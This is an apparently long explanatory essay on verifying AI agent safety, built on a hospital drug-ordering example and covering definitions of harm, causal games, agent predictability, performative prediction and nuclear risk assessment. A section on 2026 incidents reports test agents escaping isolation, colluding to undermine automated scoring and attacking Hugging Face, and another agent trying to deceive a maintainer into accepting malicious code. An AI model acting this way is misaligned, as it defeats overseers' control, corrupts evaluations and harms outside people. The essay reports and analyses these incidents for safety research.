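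When harm can be estimated, avoiding much of it may require giving up little benefit. In a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, Richens and colleagues found a dose with 90% less expected harm than the most effective dose and only 2% less average improvement. However, the 90% figure depends on the model's assumption about how the same patient would respond to different doses, which trial results alone can't confirm.

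### Harm as causing an outcome below a default

Beckers and colleagues replace the default action with a default utility, a level of well-being against which to judge the outcome. An action harms a person if it meets two conditions:

1. The actual outcome is worse for the person than the default utility.
2. The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

"Strict" harm has a further condition, that the alternative would not really have led to something worse.

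The second condition uses Halpern's definition of causation. The action and the outcome must both have happened. It must also be possible to get the better outcome by switching to the alternative action while holding some other variables at their actual values. The cause must not include anything unnecessary. Holding variables fixed distinguishes this definition from simply asking whether the outcome would have been different under the alternative action.

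The two definitions give different results for the treatments. Suppose a doctor can choose A, B or no treatment, and the default utility is the utility of recovery. Treatment B would save all 20 patients who die with A, so choosing A rather than B causes their deaths.

| Choice | Deaths per 100 | Harmed, compared with no treatment (Richens and colleagues) | Harmed, with recovery as the default (Beckers and colleagues) |
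|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Treatment A | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Treatment B | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Beckers and colleagues calculate that, in the original version of the example, the first treatment harms 16% of patients and the second harms 20%. They use this difference to explain why doctors prefer the first. The difference disappears in the version here, although the first treatment still kills nobody. Their explanation therefore depends on how many of the patients who die with the first treatment would have survived with the second.

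But they have a good objection to the other column. If no treatment is the baseline, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody. A pipeline that counted only harm would then let 50 patients die rather than use B. Richens and colleagues avoid this by weighing benefits too, and they allow other baselines. If clinical guidelines require A, the baseline can be A, and a doctor who withholds it harms 30 patients.

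Another difference is the amount of computation required. Checking the causal conditions can mean trying every alternative action and every set of variables to hold fixed. Beckers and colleagues accept that this takes too long in the worst case but expect most models to be small. Richens and colleagues reply that even their simple model of aripiprazole has a continuous range of doses, so nobody could try every dose.

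### Two causes of the same injury

Suppose a double dose kills a patient a minute before a power failure would have stopped the patient's ventilator. The patient would have died even without the double dose, so on a simple comparison of outcomes it did no harm. Under the definition by Beckers and colleagues, the double dose did harm the patient, because the modeller can hold fixed the fact that the power failure didn't actually kill the patient. If the modeller then removes the double dose, the patient lives.

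Richens and colleagues get the same answer by ignoring the path in the causal model by which the double dose prevented the other death. Beckers and colleagues object that this lets the modeller adjust the result by choosing which paths to ignore. Richens and colleagues answer that different choices correspond to different questions, and that holding facts fixed finds harm where there is none. In their example, an officer doesn't swim out to save a drowning soldier, and an enemy sniper shoots the soldier. Had the officer tried, a second sniper would have shot the soldier instead. If we hold fixed that the second sniper didn't shoot, it seems that a rescue would have worked, so the officer's inaction counts as harm, even though the soldier would have been shot either way.

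If two errors take effect at the same moment and either alone would have been fatal, neither definition counts either error as harmful by itself. Without one error, the other would still have been fatal, whichever facts the modeller held fixed. The causal definition does count the two errors together as harmful. But if two AI agents each made one of the errors, and a separate pipeline checked each agent's action while taking the other's as given, both pipelines would approve.

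### Failing to help, and choosing a baseline

Most people distinguish harming someone from failing to benefit them. If Batman considers giving Robin some golf clubs and decides to keep them, Robin is worse off than he might have been, but Batman hasn't harmed him. Both definitions can give this answer if the default action is to give no gift, or the default utility is that of having no clubs. If Robin had paid for the clubs, both could instead treat his getting them as the default, and keeping them would be harmful.

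A definition of harm based on a default utility has trouble distinguishing between causing a loss and failing to prevent one. Suppose a supplier breaks its contract with one hospital, whose patients go without a drug, while a neighbouring hospital has spare stock but no duty to lend it. To count the supplier's action as harm, the default must be that the patients have the drug, but then refusing to lend the stock also counts as harm. Richens and colleagues make this objection with a similar example. Using a default action instead avoids the problem because each party can have its own default.

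Measuring harm against a default action also raises difficulties. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who prescribes the standard medicine, which causes a rare and severe allergic reaction. If the standard treatment is the default, the doctor followed it and so did no harm. Richens and colleagues reply that no treatment is the right baseline for judging whether the medicine itself was harmful. That answers the example, but someone still has to choose the baseline before the pipeline can judge the action.

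The choice of default utility can reverse a recommendation. *Quantifying Harm* describes a patient who can take a medicine that leaves them stable, with a utility of 0.5, or have an operation that brings full health, with a utility of 1, but may kill them. Suppose the risk of death is 1%. If the default is full health, the medicine's expected harm is about 0.5 and the operation's is at most 0.01. If the patient is used to the medicine and the default is 0.5, the medicine does no harm and the operation's expected harm is 0.005. Minimising expected harm therefore favours the operation when the default is full health and the medicine when it is 0.5.

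The verdict also depends on which options the model includes. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds, but its designers allow 10 seconds for a driver to take over. The car steers into a safety fence, which injures the driver, Bob, less badly than the collision would have. If the only alternative in the model is to do nothing, the car harmed Bob, but not strictly. Bob insists that he could have swerved to safety if the car had alerted him, and adding that option makes the harm strict. Beckers and colleagues say their analysis is meant to locate this disagreement, not resolve it. That is useful to a court after a crash, but a pipeline for predicting harm needs the disagreement resolved beforehand.

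### Trade-offs between people

Each calculation so far has concerned harm to one person. Suppose five patients will die without transplants, and a hospital could save them by killing a healthy passer-by, Billy, for his organs. Adding up utilities favours killing Billy. Beckers and colleagues avoid this conclusion by taking everyone's current state of health as the default, so killing Billy harms him and leaving him alone harms nobody.

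However, this works only if the default is that the five patients die of their illnesses. In the treatment example, Beckers and colleagues took recovery as the default for patients who would otherwise die. If we use that default here, refusing to kill Billy harms the five patients. The definition therefore gives the answer most people want only if someone chooses different defaults for similar patients.

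They also recognise that it matters who is harmed. If a policy harms 1,000 people out of 100,000 by one unit each, the average harm is 0.01. If all 1,000 live in one town of 2,000, the average there is 0.5. They propose adding a penalty whenever a group's average exceeds the overall average by more than a set amount. The penalty can only protect groups that the modeller has listed in advance.

Another proposal adjusts probabilities to match how people react to risk, for instance by treating a one-in-two-million chance of a fatal crash as zero. This may describe drivers well, but it seems a poor rule for a safety pipeline because it would leave out rare disasters.

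A simpler problem is deciding whose harm to count. If the neighbour places its usual order, the hospital's large order lowers the hospital's own risk of a shortage by 7 percentage points but raises the neighbour's by 12. The large order is therefore a benefit under a specification that covers only the hospital's patients. If the specification covers both hospitals, someone has to decide how much each hospital's patients should count, which no causal model can determine.

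### Young's argument from information theory

Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that any specification of harm is necessarily incomplete. The argument compares two quantities. The entropy H(O) is the average uncertainty, in bits, about the truth *O*, here whether a randomly chosen order is harmful. It is 1 bit if half of all orders are harmful, about 0.47 bits if 10% are, and zero if all or none are. The mutual information I(O;I) is how much of that uncertainty disappears for someone who learns how the specification *I* classifies the order. Young claims that whenever H(O) is above zero,

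I(O;I) < H(O)

so the specification carries less information than the concept.

Young says this follows directly from the data processing inequality and the fact that harm is external to the AI system, but gives no proof. The inequality means that processing data can't add information about its source. If people write a specification from examples of harm, it can't carry more information about harm than the examples do, and the examples can't carry more than H(O). This shows only that I(O;I) ≤ H(O), which allows the two to be equal.

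A standard identity shows what else the argument needs:

I(O;I) = H(O) − H(O|I)

The last term is the uncertainty that remains after learning the specification's classification. The inequality is strict only if this term is above zero, which means that the specification doesn't already determine harm, but that is the conclusion Young wants to prove.

For example, suppose orders are harmful exactly when they exceed 500 doses, and 10% of orders do. The entropy is 0.47 bits, so Young's claim implies that every specification must fall short. But the rule "more than 500 doses is harmful" classifies every order correctly and carries all 0.47 bits. The rule determines the harm even though it happens to patients outside the computer. This case also has no ambiguity, although Young treats entropy above zero as a sign of ambiguity or dependence on context. Entropy is above zero whenever some orders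 are harmful and others are not.

Young also proposes I(O;I)/H(O) to measure how well aligned a system is. A rule that caught half of the harmful orders and raised no false alarms would score about 40%. A rule that got every order wrong, classifying harmful ones as safe and safe ones as harmful, would score 100%, the same as a perfect rule, because anyone who knew it was reversed could recover the correct answers.

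Young's conclusion may still be right about harm in general. The cases above are better evidence for it, because people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about defaults and whose harm counts.

### Working with an imperfect definition

One reply is that a narrow use needs only a narrow specification. A system can limit orders to 500 doses or refuse unfamiliar product codes without a definition of harm. Young similarly recommends physical limits on a robot's speed, force and reach that hold whatever its software does. Harm can still occur when these rules are followed. An order of 400 doses can leave the neighbour short, and a slow, weak robot can hand a nurse the wrong vial.

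The hospital could also keep several definitions and weight them. If it gives 70% to the comparison with no treatment and 30% to the causal definition with recovery as the default, the expected harm is 15% for no treatment, 6% for A and 20% for B, so a limit of 10% allows only A. If the pipeline instead used whichever definition gave the higher figure, the results would be 50%, 20% and 20%, and the same limit would rule out every option, including no treatment.

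Unlike the weights on theories about a supplier, the weights on definitions of harm can't be corrected by observing more outcomes, because both definitions are compatible with the same deaths. People's judgements about cases could change these weights. The approach also misses any harm that all the definitions leave out, such as a shortage at the neighbouring hospital if each definition covers only the first hospital's patients.

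A third option is a cautious proxy. When the share of patients harmed is unknown, Richens and colleagues suggest using the highest value consistent with the data, which is 0.2 for both treatments. An action that passes the test with this value also passes with the true one. But the proxy doesn't distinguish A from B. If the hospital requires benefits to be at least three times as large as harms, it will refuse both, because the estimates for each would be 50% benefited and 20% harmed. The proxy also misses harms that the trial didn't record, such as lasting pain among survivors. And because no treatment is the baseline, it doesn't count the 30 patients in every 100 who die because the hospital refused A.

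## Whether the behaviour of other agents can be predicted

Once the hospital has chosen a definition of harm, its pipeline still has to predict how much harm an order will cause. That depends partly on the neighbouring hospital that shares its supplier. The middle column of the table gives the shortage risks from the earlier example.

| Orders (hospital, neighbour) | Shortage risk (hospital, neighbour) | Risk plus waste, in points (hospital, neighbour) |
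|---|---|---|
| Usual, usual | 8%, 8% | 8, 8 |
| Large, usual | 1%, 20% | 11, 20 |
| Usual, large | 20%, 1% | 20, 11 |
| Large, large | 12%, 12% | 12, 12 |

If only shortage risk matters, a large order is better for each hospital whatever the other does, so both end up at 12% even if each one's pipeline predicted 1%. A hospital can easily predict its neighbour's order in this case, because it only needs to know that the neighbour wants to avoid shortages. Prediction is harder if each hospital's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Suppose unused doses expire, and each hospital considers this waste as bad as 10 extra percentage points of shortage risk. A hospital has waste only if it alone places a large order, because if both do, the supplier rations the drug and nothing is left over. The last column includes this penalty.

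The best response to a usual order is now a usual order (8 points rather than 11), and the best response to a large order is still a large one (12 rather than 20). The game therefore has three Nash equilibria. Both hospitals place usual orders in the first, both place large orders in the second, and each places a large order with a probability of 3/11, or about 27%, in the third. A hospital should place a large order if it thinks the probability that its neighbour will do so is above 3/11. To predict the neighbour's order, the hospital has to know what the neighbour expects it to do.

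### Combining causes and choices

Hospitals need both a causal model and game theory to answer some questions about this game. *Reasoning about causality in games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) combines the two in causal games. In an ordinary causal model, every variable has an equation or a probability distribution from the start. A causal game also has decision variables, which have no distribution until an agent chooses one, and variables for how much each agent values the outcome. Other variables represent the agents' decision rules, so the model can show that the neighbour's rule depends on the hospital's.

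Suppose both hospitals have always placed their usual orders, and the hospital's AI agent now proposes a large one. A causal model based on past quarters keeps the neighbour's order at its usual size and predicts a 1% risk. An ordinary game model identifies the equilibria, but it usually can't explicitly represent an outside change to one hospital's order. In a causal game, the effect depends on whether the neighbour finds out about the large order in time. The risk is 1% if it doesn't, but 12% if it does, because the neighbour then orders heavily too. *Causality and Strategic Reasoning* (Fox, 2024) makes the same point about supply chains, where the effect of a disruption depends on how other firms adapt and whether they know about it.

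The neighbour's reasons also affect whether an order was harmful. Suppose both hospitals ordered heavily, and the hospital's own patients faced a risk of 12%. If the neighbour was reacting to the hospital's order, a usual order would have lowered the risk to 8%, so the large order harmed those patients. If the neighbour would have ordered heavily anyway, a usual order would have raised the risk to 20%, so the large order helped them.

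Causal games can also be used to check properties of all the equilibria at once, such as whether a change would benefit an agent in every Nash equilibrium. In the game with waste, each hospital's shortage risk is between 8% and 12% in every equilibrium, so the hospital could use that range without knowing which equilibrium will occur. But the range doesn't apply if the hospitals misjudge each other. If the hospital places its usual order and the neighbour unexpectedly places a large one, the hospital's risk is 20%.

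### Knowing the game and choosing an equilibrium

Hammond and colleagues say that a causal game needs much the same assumptions as a causal model, plus assumptions about how the agents decide. These extra assumptions can be hard to justify. The hospital has to know who the players are, what they can do and what they want. A third hospital with the same supplier could change every number in the table, and so could an unlisted option, such as a contract for the supplier's entire stock.

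Aims matter just as much. If we ignore waste and assume the neighbour cares equally about the patients at both hospitals, it will place its usual order whatever the hospital does, because that keeps the total risk lower (16 points rather than 21, or 21 rather than 24). The hospital's large order then does cut its risk to 1%. The correct prediction is therefore either 1% or 12%, depending on what the neighbour wants.

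Even if the players, options and aims are known, there may be several equilibria. In one of Fox's examples, a worker is either hard-working or lazy and decides whether to get a degree. Getting one lowers a hard-working worker's payoff by 1 and a lazy worker's by 2. The employer can see only whether the worker has a degree. A job is worth 5 to the worker, and the employer gains 3 by hiring a hard-working worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard-working one.

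If half of all workers are hard-working, there is one equilibrium in which everyone gets a degree and the employer hires only graduates, and another in which nobody gets a degree and the employer hires everyone. Workers need a degree to get a job only in the first, so the effect of getting a degree depends on which equilibrium they are in. We can't tell which from the payoffs alone.

A long history can be a good reason to expect one equilibrium rather than another. If both hospitals have placed their usual orders for ten years, they will probably do so again. An agreement or a phone call may also help predict what they will do. But if the neighbour starts using an AI agent to place its orders, the old record is less useful for predicting them.

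### The difficulty of finding an equilibrium

John Nash proved in 1951 that every game with a finite number of players and options has at least one equilibrium if the players can randomise, but his proof doesn't give a fast way to find one. *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, 2005) proved that finding an equilibrium in games with four or more players is as hard as any problem in the class PPAD. Chen and Deng then extended this result to two-player games, as Daskalakis (2017) notes.

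Goldberg (2011), in *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria*, explains that a combinatorial principle guarantees a solution to every problem in the class PPAD. The principle concerns a huge but finite set of points joined by arrows, with at most one arrow into each point and at most one out. A path that starts at a point with an arrow out but none in must end somewhere, but finding the end may mean following the arrows through an astronomical number of points. Nobody has found a fast method for computing Nash equilibria, which would also provide a fast method for every other problem in PPAD.

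This result is about the hardest games, so a particular game may still be easy. For example, anyone can solve the two-hospital game by checking a few cases. Fox also shows that, in the best case, dividing a game into smaller ones makes finding an equilibrium exponentially faster than with a standard game tree.

The result also raises doubts about whether players will reach an equilibrium at all. Daskalakis and colleagues present it as evidence that players in some games would take prohibitively long to reach one. If the hospitals can't find an equilibrium, there is little reason to predict that they will play one. Even if a faster computer let the pipeline calculate the equilibrium, the prediction could still be wrong.

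### Predicting an agent from its past choices

The hospital could watch what another agent does instead of assuming what it wants. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much observers can learn this way. They assume that the agent acts as if it had a causal model of the world and chose whatever that model predicts will be best. They also assume that the model correctly predicts the effects of the agent's actions in the environment where observers have watched it, and that the observers can see how well each outcome meets the agent's goal.

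In one example, a medical AI chooses between two drugs, X and Y. Out of every 100 patients, X works for 60 and Y for 40. Blood pressure also matters. Among the 40 patients who have one particular blood pressure level, X works for all 40 and Y for only 20. A new group of patients also takes a medicine that sets everyone's blood pressure to that level. The task is to predict which drug the AI will choose for this group.

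Nobody can tell whether X or Y would work for more patients once they all have that blood pressure. Among the 40 who already had it, X works for 20 more than Y. The other 60 might all respond only to X, or all respond only to Y, once their blood pressure has changed. X could therefore work for up to 80 more patients than Y, or up to 40 fewer. The AI's model could predict any difference in this range and still fit everything people have observed.

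The AI becomes more predictable if the new situation was already common in the old data. Suppose 80 of the 100 patients had that blood pressure, and X worked for all of them and Y for half. X would lead by 40 patients, which the other 20 could not reverse, so observers could rule out Y. Bellot and colleagues prove that when their condition for ruling out a choice fails, nobody can rule it out from the same evidence, because some model that fits the observations would lead the agent to make that choice.

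If the agent knows that something has changed but the observers don't know how, the observers can't rule out any choice the agent might make, however long they have watched it. Partial information may not help much either. For example, in an older population where 90% of patients have the relevant blood pressure, the calculated range is from 55 fewer successes with X to 100 more.

The agent might also have a goal that differs from the one people measure. If the AI's own measure of health agrees with the official one in at least 90% of the cases where the official one is good, X could work for anywhere from 64 fewer patients to 82 more by the AI's measure. If nobody knows how the two measures are related, any difference is possible. This is a serious limitation for safety, because people would especially want to predict an agent whose goal is unknown.

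A verifier could model the neighbour as nondeterministic, which means allowing for a set of possible behaviours, and use these bounds to justify excluding some of them. In the original medical example, however, it would have to keep both choices.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

Agents are even harder to predict if they react to the prediction. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) calls a prediction performative if decisions based on it can influence the outcome it predicts.

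Suppose the hospital buys emergency stock whenever the forecast risk of a shortage is above 10%. The real risk is 2% with the emergency stock and 20% without it. No forecast can be correct, because the real risk is 20% if the forecast is 10% or lower, and 2% if the forecast is higher. More data wouldn't help, because the hospital's response changes abruptly at 10%. Any pipeline that permits or blocks actions at a fixed limit has the same kind of abrupt change.

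Perdomo and colleagues call a prediction performatively stable if it fits the outcomes that follow when people act on it. A stable forecast of a single risk must exist if the real risk changes continuously with the forecast. The real risk can't be below a forecast of 0% or above a forecast of 100%, so the two must be equal at some point from 0% to 100%.

For example, suppose the hospital buys more stock as the forecast rises, so that the real risk is 12% minus half the forecast. A forecast of 8% is then correct, and the hospital can find it by repeatedly replacing the forecast with the real risk that results from it. If it starts at 12%, the next forecasts are 6%, 9%, 7.5% and 8.25%, approaching 8%. If the hospital reacts more strongly, so that the real risk is 24% minus twice the forecast, 8% is still correct, but the same method moves the forecast away from it. A forecast of 9% leads to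 6%, then 12%, then 0%.

Perdomo and colleagues identify conditions under which this kind of retraining converges. For the hospital, the real risk has to change by less than the forecast does. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) notes that performative prediction relies on assumptions about how smoothly people adapt, rather than about what they want. The hospital could therefore use performative prediction without knowing its neighbour's aims, but it would need evidence of how the neighbour responds to forecasts.

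*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a much wider range of updating methods converge to stability. The methods need only have low regret, meaning that over time they do almost as well on average as the best fixed prediction in hindsight. No single forecast is stable in the emergency-stock example, so the hospital could at most have a stable pattern of changing forecasts. The forecast could keep moving between just above and just below 10%, with a shortage in 10% of quarters overall. The forecasts would be correct on average, but the pipeline has to judge each quarter's order, and the real risk in any given quarter would be 2% or 20%.

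A stable forecast can also be a bad one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which methods for finding stable predictions converge to the predictions with the largest error on the data those predictions produce. Even an accurate forecast can be harmful. In the two-hospital game with waste, a public forecast of 12% could come true because it leads each hospital to expect the other to order heavily. A forecast of 8% could also come true by shaping what each hospital expects. Both forecasts would be accurate, so the forecaster can't use accuracy to choose between them, even though one leads to more shortages.

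*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find predictions that no efficient test can distinguish from the real outcomes, even when the predictions influence those outcomes. It raises a similar concern about whether such predictions are valuable. For the hospitals, a forecast's value depends on which equilibrium it encourages.

### Preparing for the worst behaviour

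A verifier can avoid forecasting people's choices by preparing for the worst thing they might do, as Dalrymple and colleagues propose. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) similarly describes an agent and its environment as players in a game, in which the agent controls only its own moves. This approach works well against a real opponent, but it can be overly cautious when the other player is only protecting its own patients.

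In the two-hospital game, the worst case for a hospital is that its neighbour orders heavily. The hospital's risk is then 20% with a usual order and 12% with a large one, so a pipeline with a 10% limit would block both orders. A pipeline that instead chose the order with the lower worst-case risk would order heavily. If the neighbour's pipeline did the same, the guarantee of at most 12% would be correct, but both hospitals would face a 12% risk, compared with 8% if both had placed usual orders. This happens even in the version with waste, where both hospitals placing usual orders is an equilibrium.

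The result changes if each pipeline has to protect the patients at both hospitals. The worst total risk is 21 points if the hospital places its usual order and 24 if it places a large one, so both pipelines would choose usual orders and each hospital would have a risk of 8%. This works without anyone predicting the neighbour's choice, but the specification has to include the neighbour's patients.

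The supplier could also limit each hospital to its usual amount, so that neither has to plan for a large order by the other. Restricting what agents can do is often easier than predicting what they will do, but it works only if they can't get round the restriction.

### Unexpected conduct by AI agents in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking abilities of thousands of AI agents, which it intended to keep isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. Their data omitted a small part of the activity, and they had to rely heavily on often unreliable AI agents to analyse the rest.

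In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes that she had assumed a few agents had broken out separately or were working together by design, and that they were trying to get the answers to their tasks. But most of the attackers were trying to learn how the automated scoring worked so that they could undermine it. Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. A game-theoretic model in which each agent cared only about its own score would probably have predicted that agents would leave such sacrifices to others.

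A model that wrongly assumes the agents are isolated leaves out every outcome in which they coordinate. The same assumption can make a disaster seem almost impossible. If each of 1,200 agents had an independent 1% chance of joining an attack, we would expect about 12 to join, and the chance of 700 joining would be practically zero. That calculation no longer applies once the agents can recruit one another.

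Earlier evidence had given reasons to question the assumption. CyberScoop (2026), in *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, reports that, according to OpenAI, the behaviour emerged in its research environment more than two months before the breach. Axios (2026), in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI also missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their testing environments. Part of the failure, therefore, was not updating a forecast that evidence had contradicted.

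The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a smaller incident in the same month. AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, and its *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, in 10 of those runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive a software maintainer into accepting malicious code, and the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused real-world harm.

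The overall rate of about 8% (10 runs out of 122) would be a poor forecast for the next test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the 10 in 43 runs, a rate of about 21%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other one in 35 runs, and the remaining five models had none in 44. The runs also weren't independent, because some agents found and used material that an earlier agent had left behind. AISI had turned off the developers' filters against misuse, and says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

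Here the false assumption was about what the agents would do. AISI had deliberately given them internet access, expecting them to download tools, and did not anticipate that they would target real people. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models but, by its own account, didn't reassess it quickly enough as capabilities advanced.

Unusual tasks may have contributed to both incidents. In OpenAI's evaluation, the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had tasks that were accidentally impossible. Some of AISI's instructions wrongly led agents to believe that they couldn't succeed without going beyond the intended task. We may learn little about what an agent will do in these conditions from its good behaviour on solvable tasks, a gap of the kind Bellot and colleagues describe. But unusual tasks can't be the full explanation, because some of AISI's agents misbehaved even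 when they had the instructions they needed.

A worst-case model could have covered AISI's incident without anyone foreseeing a fake identity or a deceptive message, as long as it allowed for an agent using its internet access in any way it could. A verifier using that model would probably have rejected open access, which would have made the test less realistic. AISI is now building tighter network controls and monitoring that can block actions during a test, to keep its tests as realistic as it can.

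## What an incomplete model allows a safety claim to say

None of the hospital's models covers every harm, but its patients will still need medicine next week. Engineers who work on aircraft, chemical plants and reactors also routinely rely on incomplete models. They commonly hold that a model is good enough to act on if the people relying on it state what it leaves out, how far they trust its assumptions and what they will do if an assumption fails. On this view, it may be reasonable to claim that an agent is unlikely to cause specific harms under specific conditions, but not that it is safe.

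### How nuclear regulators treat omissions

When the operator of a nuclear power station asks the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to approve a change to equipment or procedures, it can support the request with a probabilistic risk assessment, the method behind the 1975 reactor study. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) gives three reasons why such an assessment may be wrong. The analysts may have used the wrong value for a quantity, such as how often a pump fails. They may have chosen the wrong model of something, such as how a pump's seals behave without cooling. Or they may have left something out, which is called completeness uncertainty.

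Analysts know about some omissions. A station may have no earthquake model, or its analysts may not have had time to model the fires that an earthquake could start. Experts haven't agreed on how to model ageing equipment or the way an organisation is run, and Drouin and colleagues say that assessments typically leave both out.

The station can extend its model to include a known omission, or show that the omission hardly matters. It can show this with a bounding analysis, in which analysts take the worst credible outcome, assign it the highest credible probability, and check that it adds almost nothing to the total risk. Suppose the hospital's model leaves out failures of the cold store, and the hospital accepts a 1% risk of a shortage each week. The worst outcome is the loss of the entire stock. If engineers can show that this happens at most once in 10,000 weeks, it adds no more than 0.01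 percentage points to the weekly risk, and the hospital can leave these failures out of the model. If they can only show that it happens at most once in 50 weeks, the bound is 2%, which is above the accepted risk, so the hospital needs to model the failures properly or install a second cooling unit.

The method depends on which outcomes count as credible. Drouin and colleagues define a credible outcome as one that relevant experts can believe and that has a sound technical basis. Experts can't assess an outcome that none of them has thought of, and they can be wrong about the worst case, as Fukushima's designers were about tsunamis.

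For omissions nobody knows about, Drouin and colleagues point to other methods, such as safety margins. The Commission's 1995 policy also required risk assessment to support "defense in depth", its older practice of relying on several layers of protection. Neither requires a list of causes. The hospital's reserve of 120 doses protects patients from a missed delivery whatever the reason, and a nurse who checks each label might protect them from double-strength vials.

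The Commission's reviewers want more justification as the calculated risk approaches the limit. If the average estimate is a tenth of the limit or less, they generally don't audit the model. If it is close to the limit, they probably will, and they expect extra safeguards. If it is clearly over, they usually refuse the change unless it lowers the station's overall risk. This is sensible because when the estimate is a tenth of the limit, the real risk can be ten times higher without exceeding the limit. But a single omission can cause a larger error, as when the hospital's model left out the neighbour's reaction and estimated the risk at 1% when it was really 12%.

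### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when experts calculate the probability of a disaster, they are really giving its probability if their argument is sound. The argument may have a flaw in its theory, its model or its arithmetic. The full probability is

P(harm) = P(harm | sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | flawed) × P(flawed)

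Suppose a model puts the chance of harm at one in a billion. If there is one chance in 1,000 that the argument is flawed, and harm then has a probability of one in 100, the total is

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻² × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

That is one in 100,000, or ten thousand times the stated figure. Refining the model until its estimate fell to one in a trillion would barely change the total, while halving the chance of a flaw would halve it.

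Careful people make such mistakes. In 1954, American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release as much energy as about 6 million tons of TNT. It released 15 million. They had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute very little. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. A more exact calculation from the same assumption would have been just as wrong.

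A flaw also affects every decision that relies on the argument. If 1,000 hospitals each place 1,000 orders, with the probabilities above, about ten of the million orders will cause harm on average. If each hospital builds its own model, probably no more than two hospitals will have a flawed one, and each flawed model will cause about ten harmful orders. If they all use the same model, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of about 10,000 harmful orders, and otherwise there will be almost none. AI developers sell many copies of one system, so their case is more like the shared model.

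The two new numbers are hard to estimate. The best basis for estimating the chance of a flaw would be a record of how many similar arguments turned out to be wrong. To support a figure of one in 1,000, the record would need to include thousands of arguments, and nobody has such a record for AI agents. Researchers have found bugs even in formally verified systems, which suggests that flaws may not be rare.

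The hospital could use its experience from before it had a model to estimate the chance of harm if the argument is flawed. It faced an 8% risk of a shortage each quarter with its usual orders, so 8% is a reasonable starting point for a quarter in which the model is worthless. The real figure could be higher if staff trusted the model enough to reduce their reserve.

*Epistemics (Part 10)*, a post on the blog Reflective Altruism, criticises people who assign a probability such as 1% to a surprising claim without substantial new evidence, then rely on the high stakes to make their case. It calls for extensive argument instead of "manufactured probabilities". The criticism applies here to both critics and developers, because either can choose numbers that suit them.

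| Chance that the argument is flawed | Chance of harm if it is | Total chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 90 million |

Someone who can't justify a figure for the last step can assume that a flaw always leads to harm. The total is then at most the model's figure plus the chance of a flaw, or just over one in 1,000 in the original example. Dalrymple and colleagues' (1 − ε)ⁿ guarantee rests on the same assumption. The assumption removes the need to invent a number, but it means that nobody can claim a risk lower than the chance that their argument is flawed.

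A second argument helps if it would fail for different reasons. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. But if a tenth of the flaws in the first argument also affect the second, perhaps because both use the same demand figures, that chance rises to about 1 in 10,000.

### What a clean record adds

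Testing provides evidence that doesn't depend on the model. If an agent causes harm in a fraction *p* of independent trials, the chance of *n* harmless trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So after *n* harmless trials, a tester can be 95% confident that the rate of harm is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 harmless trials. If one trial causes harm, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, and showing the same rate takes about 4,700 trials in total.

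Small tests therefore support only weak claims. In the AISI cybersecurity challenge, five of the seven models took no unsanctioned actions in a combined 44 runs. Even if those runs had been independent and the five models identical, the true rate of unsanctioned actions could have been as high as 7%.

The hospital would need 58 years to place 3,000 weekly orders. If 500 hospitals used the same agent, they could place that many in six weeks, but six weeks of summer orders would provide little evidence about winter, and a single supplier could disrupt all 500 hospitals at once. Trials are also less informative if the agent can recognise them. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) says that testers increasingly struggle with models that detect a test and adapt to it.

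A clean record supports a stronger claim when combined with a proof. Suppose reviewers are 90% confident that the proof and all its assumptions hold, in which case the agent never causes harm under current conditions. If the proof or an assumption fails, they have no idea what the failure rate is. Whatever that rate is, after 1,000 harmless orders the chance that the next 1,000 will also be harmless is at least about 97%. The chance is lowest when the rate is about one in 1,400. A much higher rate would almost certainly have caused harm already, and a much lower one probably won't cause harm in the next 1,000 orders. Someone without a proof who considered every failure rate equally likely would put the chance at only about 50%.

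Safety engineers call this conservative Bayesian inference. It is a good reason to prove what one can, even with an incomplete model. But the reviewers still have to justify the 90%, and the result no longer applies if conditions change.

### Safety cases and the search for defeaters

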